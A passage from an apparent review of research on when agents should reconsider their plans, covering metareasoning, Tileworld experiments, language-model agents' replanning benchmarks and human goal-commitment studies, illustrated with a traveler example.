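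The traveler would have the same trouble. Suppose that estimating the chance that the train is now the wrong choice costs her 1 on Thursday. If her estimate is 0.1, she boards the train as she would have anyway, and her total expected cost rises from 3 to 4. She shouldn't make the estimate unless it is likely enough to change whether she deliberates, and she would need another estimate to know how likely that is.

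An agent can stop the regress only by doing something at some level without first calculating whether to do it. Lin and colleagues use a shortcut in which the agent assumes that its next step of thinking will be its last, so it has to predict only how much that step would improve its plan. It repeats the calculation at every step, so it can still go on thinking. The shortcut undervalues thoughts that are useful only in combination. The traveler might switch to the car if she found both clear roads and a parking space, but neither finding alone would change her mind, so an agent using the shortcut wouldn't check either. Their agents performed well in experiments despite this limitation, but the test domains were synthetic.

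Another solution is to do the metareasoning in advance. Choosing computations optimally is intractable, so *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) proposes an algorithm that learns an approximate policy for choosing them. Icard notes that a designer can also build an answer to the think-or-act question into the agent. He adds that an agent can't in general settle by deliberation which way of thinking is best for it overall, because starting to deliberate already rules out every way of thinking that begins differently.

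Working out a test in advance is itself a kind of delegation, because earlier thought about when to deliberate replaces later thought about it. This can take a lot of effort and still be worthwhile, because the agent uses the result many times. If the traveler makes the same kind of trip every week and spends 50 working out which alerts are worth attending to, a free alert that saves her 0.92 per trip makes up for the 50 after 55 trips. The regress is a serious problem for an agent that calculates every time whether to think, but much less of a problem for one with a ready-made test, provided that a person or a learning process has made the test a good one.

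### Cariani's objections

Cariani doubts that metareasoning is a helpful way to describe what such agents do. The main target is a rule for Tileworld that Schut, Wooldridge and Simon Parsons published in 2004. The agent takes its average distance from all the places on the board and divides it by the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. If its distance from the hole it intends to fill is smaller than the result, it carries on. Suppose that hole is 6 steps away and the average distance is 10. With an estimate of one new hole, the result is 10 and the agent carries on. With an estimate of two, the result is 5 and it reconsiders.

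The comparison is supposed to estimate whether deliberating is better than continuing. Cariani objects that it omits factors that clearly matter, including how many points the new holes are worth and how close they are. The relevant factors may also change during a run. An agent that needs only a few more points to reach a target should care about a small hole nearby, while one that wants as many points as possible may not. Cariani's deeper objection is that the agent is just running a simple test on its surroundings. The test doesn't involve metareasoning if that word means using a special faculty for reasoning about one's own reasoning. If the word only means that something determines whether the agent deliberates, then every act of reconsideration counts as metareasoning and the word explains very little.

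This is a fair description of what the agent does, but the value of computation can still be used to judge the test. The traveler who responds to an alert isn't reasoning about her reasoning either, yet the calculation that gave 2.08 still shows why her habit is better than ignoring the alert or rethinking every Thursday. She can have a good test without being able to say why it is good, and the person who designs it for her needs to know only how often it goes off in good and bad cases and how much she loses by each mistake.

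### Testing Cariani's rule

Cariani's own rule compares options by their "determinants", the features that affect how valuable they are. The override fires if a new option is much better than the current intention on at least one determinant that the agent already knows, or can estimate at almost no cost:

*dᵢ*(new option) − *dᵢ*(current intention) > *τᵢ*.

Here *dᵢ* is how well an option does on determinant *i*, and *τᵢ*, which can differ for each determinant, is the size of improvement needed to trigger the override. Cariani points out that Pollack and Ringuette's Tileworld rule, which compares only the points for each hole, is a special case. An agent need not add up determinants when it deliberates. It could evaluate options some other way and keep a rough model of its own preferences only for deciding when to reconsider.

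Suppose the traveler knows the fare, journey time and departure time of each option. She reconsiders if a new option would save her $30, take 45 minutes less, or let her leave an hour later. Her train costs $50, and on Wednesday a colleague offers her a free lift that leaves at about the same time and takes slightly longer. The $50 saving triggers the override, so she thinks about the lift. She then remembers that the colleague is staying overnight, which would leave her with no way home, and keeps her plan. The rule made her think a little without changing her plan, but it worked as intended, since an override is supposed to be quick and sometimes wrong.

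Suppose the railway adds an express that leaves 50 minutes later, takes 40 minutes less and costs $25 less. It arrives only 10 minutes later than her train and is better in every other respect, but she doesn't consider it because none of the improvements reaches its threshold. She could avoid this mistake by also reconsidering whenever several small improvements add up, but then she would have to weigh them against each other, which is what she does when she deliberates. She could also lower her thresholds, but this would cause more false alarms, especially if she tracks many determinants. If an option that isn't worth taking has a 10% chance of reaching the threshold on any one determinant, and the determinants are independent, then with ten determinants it has a 65% chance of triggering the override.

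The rule also doesn't account for how much deliberation would cost at the time. A saving of $30 might be worth thinking about on Wednesday evening but not when the train is about to leave. Cariani mentions, in discussing another rule, that a threshold could depend on the time or the context. The same change would help here, because the thresholds could then be higher when *c* is higher.

A less obvious difficulty is that a new option can trigger the override only if it answers the same question as something the agent already intends. The lift and the train both answer the question of how to get to the meeting. But suppose a company offers the traveler a job interview on Thursday morning. If her plan settles how to get to the meeting, she will ignore the offer, because the interview doesn't answer that question. If her plan settles how to spend Thursday morning, the interview competes with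 the train and can trigger the override. Cariani assumes that the agent already knows which question each option answers, but in a case like this, whether she reconsiders depends largely on that classification.

The known-determinant rule avoids the regress, and unlike the Tileworld rules, it applies to many kinds of task. How well it works depends on how often it triggers useful and useless deliberation, and Cariani agrees that the rule still needs to be tested against the alternatives in simulations.

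### Repairing a plan or starting again

So far, reconsidering has meant a single kind of fresh deliberation, but an agent whose plan has broken also has to decide how much of it to reopen. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models this choice mathematically. The paper is an unreviewed preprint dated November 2026. Its author works at Omega Venture Partners, an AI investment firm, and discloses a possible financial interest in companies the subject affects.

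Suppose the traveler has planned a whole trip, with a train, a hotel, two meetings and a dinner, and the railway cancels the train. She can repair the plan by finding another train and adjusting whatever depended on the first one. She can replan the trip from scratch, or she can abandon it. Let *d* be the share of the plan that the disruption affects, counting every step that depends on a broken one. The model gives the three responses these values:

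- Repair: *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*ᵣ(*d*) − σ*n*δᵣ(*d*)
- Replan: *V* − *c*ₚ − σ*n*δₚ
- Abandon: *W*

*V* is the value of the best plan now available, and Δ(*d*) is how far the repaired plan's value falls below *V*. Repairing costs *c*ᵣ(*d*) and replanning costs *c*ₚ. The plan has *n* actions, and δᵣ(*d*) and δₚ measure how much of the plan changes under repair and replanning, respectively. The "stability price", σ, is the cost of changing one action when other people have relied on the plan.

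Repair becomes less attractive as the damage spreads, because it costs more and produces a worse plan. When replanning is worth more than abandoning, the best policy is to repair the plan if *d* is below some threshold and replan if *d* is above it. If the stability price is high enough, repair is better than replanning at any level of damage. With Tewari's illustrative figures (30 actions and a replanning cost of 3), the threshold is about 0.32 if σ is zero, so the agent repairs its plan when less than about a third of it is affected. If σ is 0.25, the threshold is about 0.65.

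A plan whose steps depend on each other may reach the threshold for *d* sooner. If ten steps form a single chain and one breaks at random, the agent has to check an average of 5.5 steps, counting the broken one. With two separate chains of five, the average is 3, and if all the steps are independent, the agent has to check only the broken one. The traveler is therefore more likely to have to replan if every appointment depends on the one before it. Tewari treats these figures as upper limits, because a good substitute for the broken step may leave the rest of the plan intact.

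Tewari also concludes that it is worth checking how bad the damage is only if it could fall on either side of the threshold, which matches the traveler's experience with her phone. If the damage is almost always severe and replanning is better than giving up, the agent should replan without checking.

In a version of the model with repeated disruptions, the agent can also keep a plan that no longer quite fits its circumstances. If every revision takes some minimum effort, keeping the plan is best when the mismatch is small enough, even though the agent would never choose that plan if it were starting afresh. The traveler is in this position when her chance of being wrong is above zero but below 0.2.

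### If replanning were free

Tewari expects language models to reduce the effort of replanning. If *c*ₚ and σ are both zero, the threshold is also zero, and the agent should replan after every disturbance. If other people rely on the plan, σ is positive and the threshold stays above zero. With Tewari's illustrative figures and a σ of 0.25, reducing *c*ₚ to zero lowers the threshold only from 0.65 to about 0.48. Tewari concludes that an agent that can replan without effort should stick to a plan only because other people or agents are relying on it. William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati argued informally for something similar in 2005.

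The result follows in a few lines from the formulas, so the main question is whether the formulas describe real agents. Their most important assumption is that replanning always achieves *V*, the value of the best plan available. In practice, a planner with no cost can still make mistakes. An appendix to the paper allows for this by letting replanning succeed with probability *q*, so that unreliability acts like an extra cost. Suppose a good plan is worth 40, giving up is worth 20, repairs always succeed, and a planner with no cost succeeds nine times out of ten. Replanning then has an effective cost of 0.1 × (40 − 20) = 2. With σ at zero and the other illustrative figures unchanged, the agent should still repair its plan when the damage is below about 0.24, even if nobody else depends on the plan. Similarly, if the traveler thinks less clearly on Thursday than she did on Monday, she has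 a reason to keep Monday's plan even if thinking again has no cost.

The result also assumes that even slight damage makes repair costly or leaves the agent with a worse plan. Tewari relaxes this assumption and finds that if small repairs cost nothing and do no harm, an agent will keep making them however low the cost of replanning falls. Tewari explains σ in terms of other people, but it is a cost for each action that changes, so a cancellation fee would have the same effect unless the value of the new plan already accounted for it.

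The published evidence that Tewari cites is consistent with the model but doesn't test this result. In a 2026 benchmark of travel-planning agents, Yuan and colleagues found that repair methods preserved 86–92% of an itinerary, compared with 57–65% for full replanning. Full replanning did better than repair only when several disruptions were combined and the strongest model did the planning. Tewari placed these findings on a diagram of his model's predictions without fitting the model's parameters to them. Tewari's paper also reports about 1.6 million numerical evaluations of the basic model with no violations, but these check the mathematics, not the behavior of any deployed agent.

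Even when others rely on a plan, the model gives the agent a weaker reason to leave it alone than Tewari's conclusion suggests. Replanning in the model means starting from scratch and ignoring the drawbacks of changing the old plan until the new one is finished. A better planner would consider those drawbacks when comparing possible plans. If planning this way were also reliable and took no time or effort, the agent could do it after every disturbance, and would often keep most of the old plan to avoid inconveniencing people. The traveler's colleague needs her to arrive on the train he is meeting. It makes no difference to him whether she reconsidered that morning, provided that she took him into account and still came on that train.

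## How do artificial agents fare when they reconsider more or less often?

Researchers can test how often an agent should reconsider by putting agents that reconsider more or less readily in the same environment and comparing the results. The early tests used Tileworld, the simulated grid for which several of the rules above were written. More recent tests use agents built on language models, which can produce a new plan in seconds but may produce a different one each time.

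### Tileworld

In Tileworld, which Pollack and Ringuette introduced in 1990, an agent moves around a grid one square at a time, pushing tiles into holes and avoiding obstacles. Each hole is worth a known number of points, which the agent earns by filling it. Holes appear and vanish while the agent is working, so it may set out for a hole that is gone by the time it arrives, or pass a better one that opened on the way. An experimenter can adjust how fast the holes come and go and how the agent decides what to do.

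Pollack and Ringuette's agent was a version of IRMA. Its filter override triggered deliberation when a new hole was worth more than the current one by at least a set number of points. If this threshold is 20 and the agent is heading for a hole worth 30 points, it will deliberate about a new hole worth 55 but not one worth 45. Raising the threshold makes the agent bolder. Because the rule doesn't take distance into account, the agent will deliberate about the 55-point hole even if it is at the far end of the grid, and will ignore the 45-point hole even if it is on the next square.

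The experimenters measured success in points. An agent that spends longer thinking has less time to fill holes, so its score depends on both the quality of its choices and the time it took to make them. Thinking less improves the score only if the agent uses the time saved to earn points. It is hard for a filter to prove useful in Tileworld because comparing two holes takes very little thought, so skipping the comparison saves little time.

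### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared agents with different fixed policies for how often to reconsider their plans. A fully bold agent finishes its plan before making another, while a fully cautious one plans again before every step.

Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and scored each agent by the share of available points it earned. Bold agents did better in a slowly changing world, where cautious ones spent time confirming plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better in a fast-changing world if planning was quick, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had already vanished. The score again reflected how well each agent acted after allowing for the time it spent thinking, and did not separately count the computation it saved.

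Schut and Wooldridge extended this work in 2000 by also varying how much of the world the agent could see and how predictable the results of its actions were. They still fixed each agent's policy in advance. In 2001 they repeated the earlier comparisons and got identical results. They also added an adaptive agent that chose at each point whether to deliberate or act. This agent used the distance rule that Cariani later criticized.

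The 2001 experiments used a simpler Tileworld, without tiles, in which the agent scored 10 points for reaching a hole. On a 20-by-20 grid, a new hole appeared every 60 to 240 time-steps and lasted between 240 and 960. Schut and Wooldridge ran 25 trials of 15,000 time-steps each. They set the time needed to form a plan at 0, 1, 2 or 4 time-steps and varied the world's "dynamism", the ratio of the world's speed to the agent's, from 1 to 80.

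When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one until dynamism reached about 28, after which the cautious one did better. The lifetime of the holes and the size of the grid help explain why the change came around there. At a dynamism of 28, a hole that lasts 240 to 960 time-steps gives the agent only about 9 to 34 moves to reach it. Crossing the grid takes up to 19 moves, so a bold agent would often arrive too late. At a dynamism of 1, it would have at least 240 moves and would almost always arrive in time.

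The bold agent's advantage in slow worlds is harder to explain. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that it is better to stick with a plan if the world is unlikely to change, but that depends on thinking taking time, and here it took none. An agent that replans instantly in an unchanged world should arrive at an equally good plan. The result suggests that something other than lost time can make frequent reconsideration harmful, although these experiments don't identify it.

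Longer planning times hurt the cautious agent most. If planning takes four time-steps and a move takes one, a cautious agent that plans before every move is moving in only one of every five time-steps, while a bold agent with a ten-move plan is moving in ten of every fourteen.

### The agent that chose for itself

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent scored higher than both fixed policies at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its lead over the bold agent shrank until the two were about equal. Schut and Wooldridge still judge the adaptive agent better, because it made far fewer moves for a similar score. Making fewer moves would help a delivery robot with a small battery, but Tileworld doesn't deduct points for moves. The number of moves also doesn't show how much computation the agent saved.

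Schut and Wooldridge also measured how committed the adaptive agent was to its plans. If it carried out *k* steps of an *n*-step plan before replanning, its commitment was (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), which is 0 for a cautious agent and 1 for a bold one. An agent that replanned after three steps of a six-step plan would score 2/5. Commitment fell as the world changed faster, as expected. It also fell as planning took longer, although the value of computation might seem to imply that an agent should replan less often when planning takes longer.

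They explain that the longer an agent plans, the more the world can change in the meantime, so its plan is more likely to need replacing. This effect is real, but it has to be weighed against the time replanning would take. The adaptive agent's rule had no term for planning time, so it couldn't do this. With such a rule, an agent may replan too readily when planning is slow, which would fit the adaptive agent's loss of its lead over the bold agent.

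### The limits of a toy world

These experiments gave clear evidence that no single level of boldness is best everywhere, and that an agent can do well by adjusting its own. But the agent's problem was easier than the traveler's in several ways. The agent knew what each hole was worth. In the 2001 experiments all holes were worth the same, so a rule that ignored their value, as Cariani complained, could not do worse as a result. The agent also knew in advance how often holes tended to appear, and that rate stayed the same throughout a run. Schut and Wooldridge acknowledged that these were demanding assumptions and planned to have later agents learn the rates.

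The holes were also independent of one another, so an agent that changed its target didn't have to cancel anything or tell anyone. The traveler, by contrast, has a lunch and a colleague at the station to think about. Tileworld therefore leaves out much of the coordination that makes a stable plan useful. When the 2001 agent deliberated, it also always found the nearest hole and the fastest way there, whereas a person or a language model that reconsiders may replace its plan with a worse one.

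### Planning at every step

A language-model agent repeatedly sends the model a description of the situation and carries out the action the model writes in reply. In a common method called ReAct, the model reasons in words before each action. This takes extra computation, usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested whether planning before every action was worth it.

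Paglieri and colleagues gave a model, Llama-3.3-70B, two kinds of task. In one, it searched for a route through a graph but could see only the nearby part. In the other, Crafter, it had to survive, gather materials and make tools in a small world modeled on Minecraft. One version of the agent never wrote a plan, while the others wrote one every step, every two steps, every four, and so on. Each version played 100 randomly generated games of each kind, and the researchers recorded its progress and the number of tokens it wrote.

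On both tasks, the agent did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. Planning more often than that used more tokens and produced worse results, so over that part of the range there was no trade-off between acting well and saving computation. A similar pattern appeared with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in a set of text adventure games, though the best frequency varied.

Paglieri and colleagues think the agent that planned at every step lost because its behavior was unstable. In the graph task it retraced its path more than any other version, which suggests that it kept changing its plans about where to go. They also suspect that long records of past reasoning made it harder for the model to attend to what mattered. The agent did not lose by running out of time, because the games paused while the model wrote.

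An agent that keeps reconsidering can take much longer to reach its goal. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with equally good exits four steps to its left and four to its right. If it picks one and keeps going, it gets out in 4 steps. If it chooses again at every step by tossing a fair coin, it takes 16 steps on average, and with exits ten steps away it takes 100 instead of 10. Each choice can still be reasonable when the agent makes it. A perfect planner would notice after one step that one exit was now closer and keep going toward it, but a planner too rough to notice small differences needs some other reason to continue, such as having already decided.

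Reconsidering can harm an inconsistent planner even if it takes no time or computation. The amount of harm should depend on the planner, though. Paglieri and colleagues mostly used models from 2024, and a model that planned more consistently might lose less by planning often.

### Learning when to plan

When told to plan only when necessary, the model tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games of Crafter in which a larger model had planned at varying intervals. It then learned by trial and error through reinforcement learning, which rewarded progress in the game and penalized the tokens it used for plans.

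To isolate the effect of the plans, the researchers trained another copy of the agent on the same actions with the plans removed. The copy that had seen plans made more progress, both after imitation and after practice. But an agent that learned to plan by practice alone, without first imitating examples of how to use plans, did worse than one that never planned.

The trained small model earned an average reward of 0.387, compared with 0.379 for the untrained large one, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. The rewards are close, so the main gain is in computation. Only the small model had practiced the game, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of planning at the right moments from the benefit of practice. In a language model's evaluation of the plans, practice increased the share the agent completed successfully from 16% to 20%, and the share it appropriately discarded from 35% to 41%.

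When Paglieri and colleagues increased the penalty for planning, the agent wrote fewer and shorter plans without doing much worse. They infer that it had begun to absorb its planning into the way it chose actions. If so, it was acting more like the commuter who takes the same train out of habit than the traveler who carries out Monday's decision. It would still be saving thought, but without an explicit plan that anyone could inspect or change. Such plans proved valuable when people supplied them, because the trained agent followed them well enough to collect diamonds, the last achievement in the game, which it never managed alone.

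### Replanning on a cue

An agent can also wait for a cue before it replans, as the traveler waits for an alert on her phone. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) compares several such cues for an agent that works with a partner and must infer what the partner is doing. The proposed agent replans when the partner's behavior contradicts the agent's beliefs. The other versions receive the same observations and statement of beliefs, and differ only in what makes them stop and replan.

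The following results are from one of the settings:

| When the agent replans | Replans per episode | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| When its beliefs are contradicted | 2 | 1,533 |
| Every ten steps | 43 | 1,490 |
| When the partner finishes a task or holds a relevant item | 169 | 1,510 |
| When a separate language model judges that it should | 119 | 1,480 |

The rewards differ by less than 4%, while the number of replans differs by a factor of more than 80. In some other settings, one of the frequent replanners got higher rewards, but none did so consistently. The clearest result is therefore that replanning less often saves computation, while the agent's actions remain about as good. The version that asked a language model whether to replan was an especially inefficient way to override a plan, because it called a language model to make the check and still triggered 119 replans.

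Replanning is more clearly valuable when the agent has learned something since it made its plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compares the plans that web agents make before and after exploring the sites they work on. After one round of replanning, the agents completed significantly more of their subgoals, and their overall success rate improved. Yet the share of plans that perfectly matched a human plan for the same task fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language, and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in a formal planning language.

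The improvement in completed subgoals is evidence of better action, but any saving in thought wasn't measured. The fall in matches doesn't cast much doubt on the improvement, since a plan made after looking around a site can reasonably differ from one that seemed sensible beforehand. The fall does show that judging a new plan by its resemblance to a model answer can make useful reconsideration look like a mistake.

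Counting how often an agent calls its planner can also be misleading because not every call reopens a decision. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a conservative agent that relies only on facts it has observed. It might plan as far as the next unexplored room and extend the plan once there. An aggressive agent fills in the missing facts with assumptions, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the environment rejects an action. The conservative agent may call its planner more often, but often it is filling a gap it left on purpose, as Bratman's traveler does when he works out how to get to the airport. A count of planner calls would make it look cautious even if it never reconsidered anything.

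### How much of a broken plan to reopen

When a plan becomes impossible to carry out, the agent has to decide how much of it to change. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, tested this on travel itineraries in which a flight, hotel or attraction had become unavailable. Their benchmark, which Tewari cites, has 500 cases with one disruption and 200 with two or three at once. All can be solved except 125 of the single-disruption cases, which would require changing what the traveler asked for. In those cases, the agent succeeds if it recognizes the conflict.

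They compared three methods. In full replanning, a language model extracts the traveler's requirements and passes them to a constraint solver, a program that searches for a combination meeting all of them. The solver builds a new itinerary without trying to preserve the old one. Hierarchical repair uses no language model. It breaks the old itinerary into tasks and subtasks, replaces the part that failed, and widens the repair if that isn't enough. In local editing, a language model changes only individual items. The table gives the results, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model.

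| | Full replanning | Hierarchical repair | Local editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, single disruption | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| Success, several disruptions | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Itinerary preserved, single | 65% | 93% | 93% |
| Itinerary preserved, several | 57% | 87% | 86% |
| Language-model tokens, single | 1,369 | 0 | 23,469 |
| Language-model tokens, several | 1,594 | 0 | 67,631 |

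No method came first on every measure. For single disruptions, full replanning and hierarchical repair differed by one case in 500, which Yuan and colleagues consider too little to rank them. When there were several disruptions, full replanning did better with only one of the three language models they tried, Gemini. Full replanning had a higher overall success rate than local editing on single disruptions with two of the models, but a lower one with the third.

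This benchmark measures both action and computation, and its results give little support to the idea that changing less always requires less thought. Local editing typically made one change in response to one disruption, but it used about 17 times as many tokens as full replanning, which left most of the work to the solver. With several disruptions, hierarchical repair took a median of 2.3 seconds but an average of 20.2 seconds, 18 of which came from the 12 cases out of 200 that reached the 300-second limit.

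Hierarchical repair preserved more of the itinerary than full replanning did. Among the 346 single-disruption cases that both methods solved, replanning made an average of 6.8 changes and repair made one, so the difference does not come only from the methods solving different cases. But the full-replanning method had no instruction to keep the old itinerary, and the methods also differed in the feedback they received and the options they could consider, so the benchmark is better evidence about these three programs than about replanning and repair in general.

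### When the user's aim changes

An agent may also have to reconsider because the person it works for has changed her mind. By then it may have run searches and other operations whose results are still useful. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) studies how an agent should decide which earlier results to keep, adjust or throw away.

Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location, and then filtered the rest by rating. If the user then asks it to check the reviews too, the agent can keep all its work and add a step. If she says she would rather be near the airport, the location filter is out of date, and so is the rating filter, because the agent applied it to the wrong list of hotels. An agent that examines the rating filter on its own may miss this, since the user hasn't changed her mind about ratings.

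Chowdhury proves that this difficulty affects any fixed rule that considers each step separately. The agent can't tell from the rating filter's own requirement whether the list the filter worked on is still good. It must therefore either always keep the filter's result, which will sometimes be out of date, or always redo the work, which will sometimes be unnecessary. The solution is to record which requirements each step depended on. A language model then has to answer only one question, about what the user changed, and an ordinary program traces the consequences through the plan.

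In a test with 1,080 changes to travel tasks, starting over cost an average of 119.15, based on the benchmark's prices for its tools. Keeping exactly the right results cut this by 43%, to 67.95, with every answer correct. Keeping everything gave correct answers in only 67% of cases, and continuing with the old plan never did. GPT-4o achieved 44% of the possible savings when it judged each step separately, but 90% when it answered the single question about what had changed, even though the requests were paraphrased to make them harder to classify.

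These figures mostly measure savings in searches and other operations rather than in deliberation. They also depend on a complete record. If an agent didn't record that it had chosen a hotel partly for its distance from the station, nothing would prompt it to reconsider the hotel when the user changed her train.

In a smaller experiment, Chowdhury had a GPT-5 agent continue 120 tasks after the goal changed. With the earlier results and the full record of its previous messages, the agent succeeded 11% of the time, no better than when it started over. With the same results but only a summary of what it had done and what remained, it succeeded 52% of the time. On the 12 tasks it completed both ways, it also used 41% fewer tool calls with the summary, though that is a small sample. The agent apparently did better with the conclusions of its earlier work than with the full history of how it reached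 them. However, it still needs a record of what those conclusions depended on to know which ones to drop.

### Do fast-changing environments still favor caution?

The Tileworld experiments found that if planning is quick, an agent should reconsider more often in a faster-changing world. The main language-model experiments don't test this directly. Paglieri and colleagues' games paused while the agent thought, which is like setting the planning time in Tileworld to zero, and they didn't vary how fast the games changed. Yuan and colleagues presented all the disruptions together, before the agent started to revise its plan. Chowdhury's method assumes that the plan doesn't change while an operation is running.

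Tests that pause the world while the agent plans hide delays that could matter a lot in practice. With several disruptions, local editing took Yuan and colleagues' agent an average of 32 seconds with Gemini. That hardly matters for a trip next month, but someone trying to get one of the last seats on a flight could lose it in that time. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) deals with robots and other agents that can't stop the world while they think. Each time such an agent replans, it may send the model its task, its recent observations, a record of failures and messages from other agents. This material accumulates, so replanning gets slower and less predictable as the work goes on. The proposed controller decides at each opportunity whether to replan, and limits the tokens and time available if it does. Schut and Wooldridge held planning time constant within each experiment,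 but an agent whose planning gets slower might do best to start out cautious and become bolder, even if the world keeps changing at the same rate.

The experiment with a partner also suggests that the overall rate of change may be the wrong thing to measure. The partner finished a task or picked up something relevant often enough to trigger 169 replans in an episode, yet an agent that replanned only twice did just as well. In Tileworld, any new hole might be a better target, so more change nearly always meant more reasons to reconsider. In other environments, most changes may not affect the agent's plan. Dozens of trains come and go at the traveler's station every hour, but she has reason to reconsider only when a change on the departure board affects her train.

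## Do people reuse earlier decisions to save thought?

Researchers can count how often an artificial agent calls its planner, but they have to infer what a person thought about from what she did and how long she took. Several experiments show people sticking with a goal more than an ideal planner would, but it is harder to show that they do this to save thought.

### Pushed off course

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had 50 students steer a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants. The restaurants were the same distance from the start, between 8 and 12 steps. The students had to reach one as quickly and in as few steps as possible. The researchers warned them that each step had a 10% chance of ending in a random drift to a nearby square, but didn't mention picking a restaurant and sticking with it.

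In the first nine rounds, the drifts were random. In the tenth, as soon as the student first moved toward one restaurant and away from the other, the game pushed the figure one square the opposite way. On this layout, the push left the restaurant the student had been heading for two steps farther away than the other one. None of the students noticed anything unusual about the round.

Cheng and colleagues ran the same task with a planner based on a Markov decision process. At every step it favored the move with the highest expected value, with some random error, regardless of where it had been heading. They also examined the random drifts that happened to leave the first restaurant no closer than the other, and repeated the deliberate push with 20 students on maps with barriers.

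| Situation after the push | People who kept their first goal | Planner runs that did |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate push, first goal now farther | 35 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Random drift, first goal now farther | 12 of 14 | 0 of 10 |
| Random drift, goals equally far | 30 of 41 | 26 of 52 |
| Deliberate push on maps with barriers, goals equally far | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

When the two goals were equally far away, the planner chose each about half the time, but people clearly preferred the goal they had been heading for. When that goal was farther away, most people took the longer route to it, although they had been told to avoid longer routes.

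The game recorded only people's moves, so these figures show how often they revised their goal but not how often they reconsidered it. A student could have looked at the map again, which saved no thought, and still gone on to the first restaurant.

### Settling early

In another experiment, students reached a crossroads and chose between two equally short paths. One led to only one of two restaurants, while the other kept both within easy reach. When the crossroads was four steps from the start, students took the path to a single restaurant about 86% of the time. When it was at the start or one step away, they had no clear preference. In an online version, people chose the single-restaurant path 64% of the time after four steps, but only 34% of the time when they had to choose at once. The layout of the barriers can't explain the preference, because it disappeared when Cheng and colleagues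 moved the restaurants so that both paths stayed open.

Cheng and colleagues call this self-binding and compare it to Ulysses at the mast. In Ferrero's terms, it is closer to precommitment than to delegation, because taking the path makes the other restaurant a worse option later. The behavior suggests that people who have settled on a goal like to make it hard to reconsider, while those who haven't had time to settle prefer to keep their options open.

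A third experiment tested whether people also settle on the goal after next. Twenty students moved around a screen eating dots. Two dots were visible at a time, and whenever a student ate one, a new one appeared. If she had already planned to eat the remaining dot next, she should have favored it over the new one. When the old and new dots were equally far away, students chose the old one somewhat more often and set off toward it faster, after 353 milliseconds on average instead of 405. When one dot was five steps farther away than the other, students chose the farther dot 17% of the time if it was the old one and 4% of the time if it was the new one.

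Students changed plans in 83% of cases when doing so would save five steps. Their choices depended heavily on how far away the new dot was, so they must usually have taken some notice of it. Their bias could mean that they sometimes skipped the comparison, which would save thought, or that they always compared the dots but slightly favored the old one, which would not. The faster starts might also be due to the old dot having been on the screen for some time, while students had to find the new one.

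### Saved thought and its rivals

Cheng and colleagues think saving computation probably explains part of what they found. Someone with a plan only has to follow it, while switching takes mental effort and requires a new plan. But they give reasons for doubt. On an empty grid, finding a new route is easy. They cite a study by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz in which adults and young children chose between two ways to help, such as feeding a hungry kitten, and tended to keep their choice even after it became the harder one. That task required almost no planning. And a person who prefers the path that leads to only one restaurant first has to work out which path that is, which may take more thought than the preference saves.

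If people stick with goals to save thought, they should do so more when replanning is harder. When both goals were equally far away, 95% of students kept their first goal on maps with barriers, compared with 73% on empty grids. But the students on the maps with barriers had already played 288 rounds and had taken at least ten steps before the push. Cheng and colleagues found that people stuck more firmly to a goal when they had taken more steps before revealing it, so the barriers may not explain the difference. They suggest directly varying how hard it is to plan.

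Their other explanation is that commitment makes people predictable. Someone who has learned to make her aims clear to others may keep doing so when alone. In three later experiments, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues found that people committed more strongly in front of others. The route was no harder to plan with someone watching, so saved computation doesn't readily explain the increase. It could still explain why people commit when alone.

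The students may also have had little earlier thought to reuse, since the restaurants were equally good and a student may simply have picked one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people start moving without a clear intention and then infer one from their own movements, which makes them more likely to continue the same way. *Embodied decisions as active inference* describes a model in which the position of a simulated hand likewise affects which target the agent infers it is choosing. In 100 trials, the agent changed its mind 29 times when the targets were close together and 8 times when they were far apart. People also change their minds less often when targets are farther apart. If something like this happened on the grid, a student who kept going was relying on the moves she had already made, not on an earlier comparison like the one the traveler made on Monday.

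People also persist in tasks where switching has a more obvious disadvantage. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, participants collected seafood and received a reward only for a full net, so they had to stay with one kind over many trials. They stuck with their goal more than an optimal model did, even though the model accounted for what was already in the net. The paper links commitment to selective attention, which would make sense if people, like an IRMA agent, protect a plan partly by deliberating about fewer alternatives.

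*Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* explains the saved effort more explicitly. The instructed goal switched between seeking a reward and avoiding a punishment, and people tended to keep avoiding punishment when it was no longer the goal. An agent that always pursues both goals can still use everything it has learned about its options, without the effort of switching.

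People can also save thought without relying on an earlier decision. *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit* (Ott, Marković and colleagues, 2020) compared people with a planner that looked all the way ahead. Early in each sequence, when both goals were distant and planning was most complex, people's choices differed from the planner's 42% of the time on average. Ott and colleagues attribute this to people mixing planning with simple rules of thumb. So a departure from the best plan is evidence of delegation only if it favors what the person had previously chosen.

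### Storing parts of a plan

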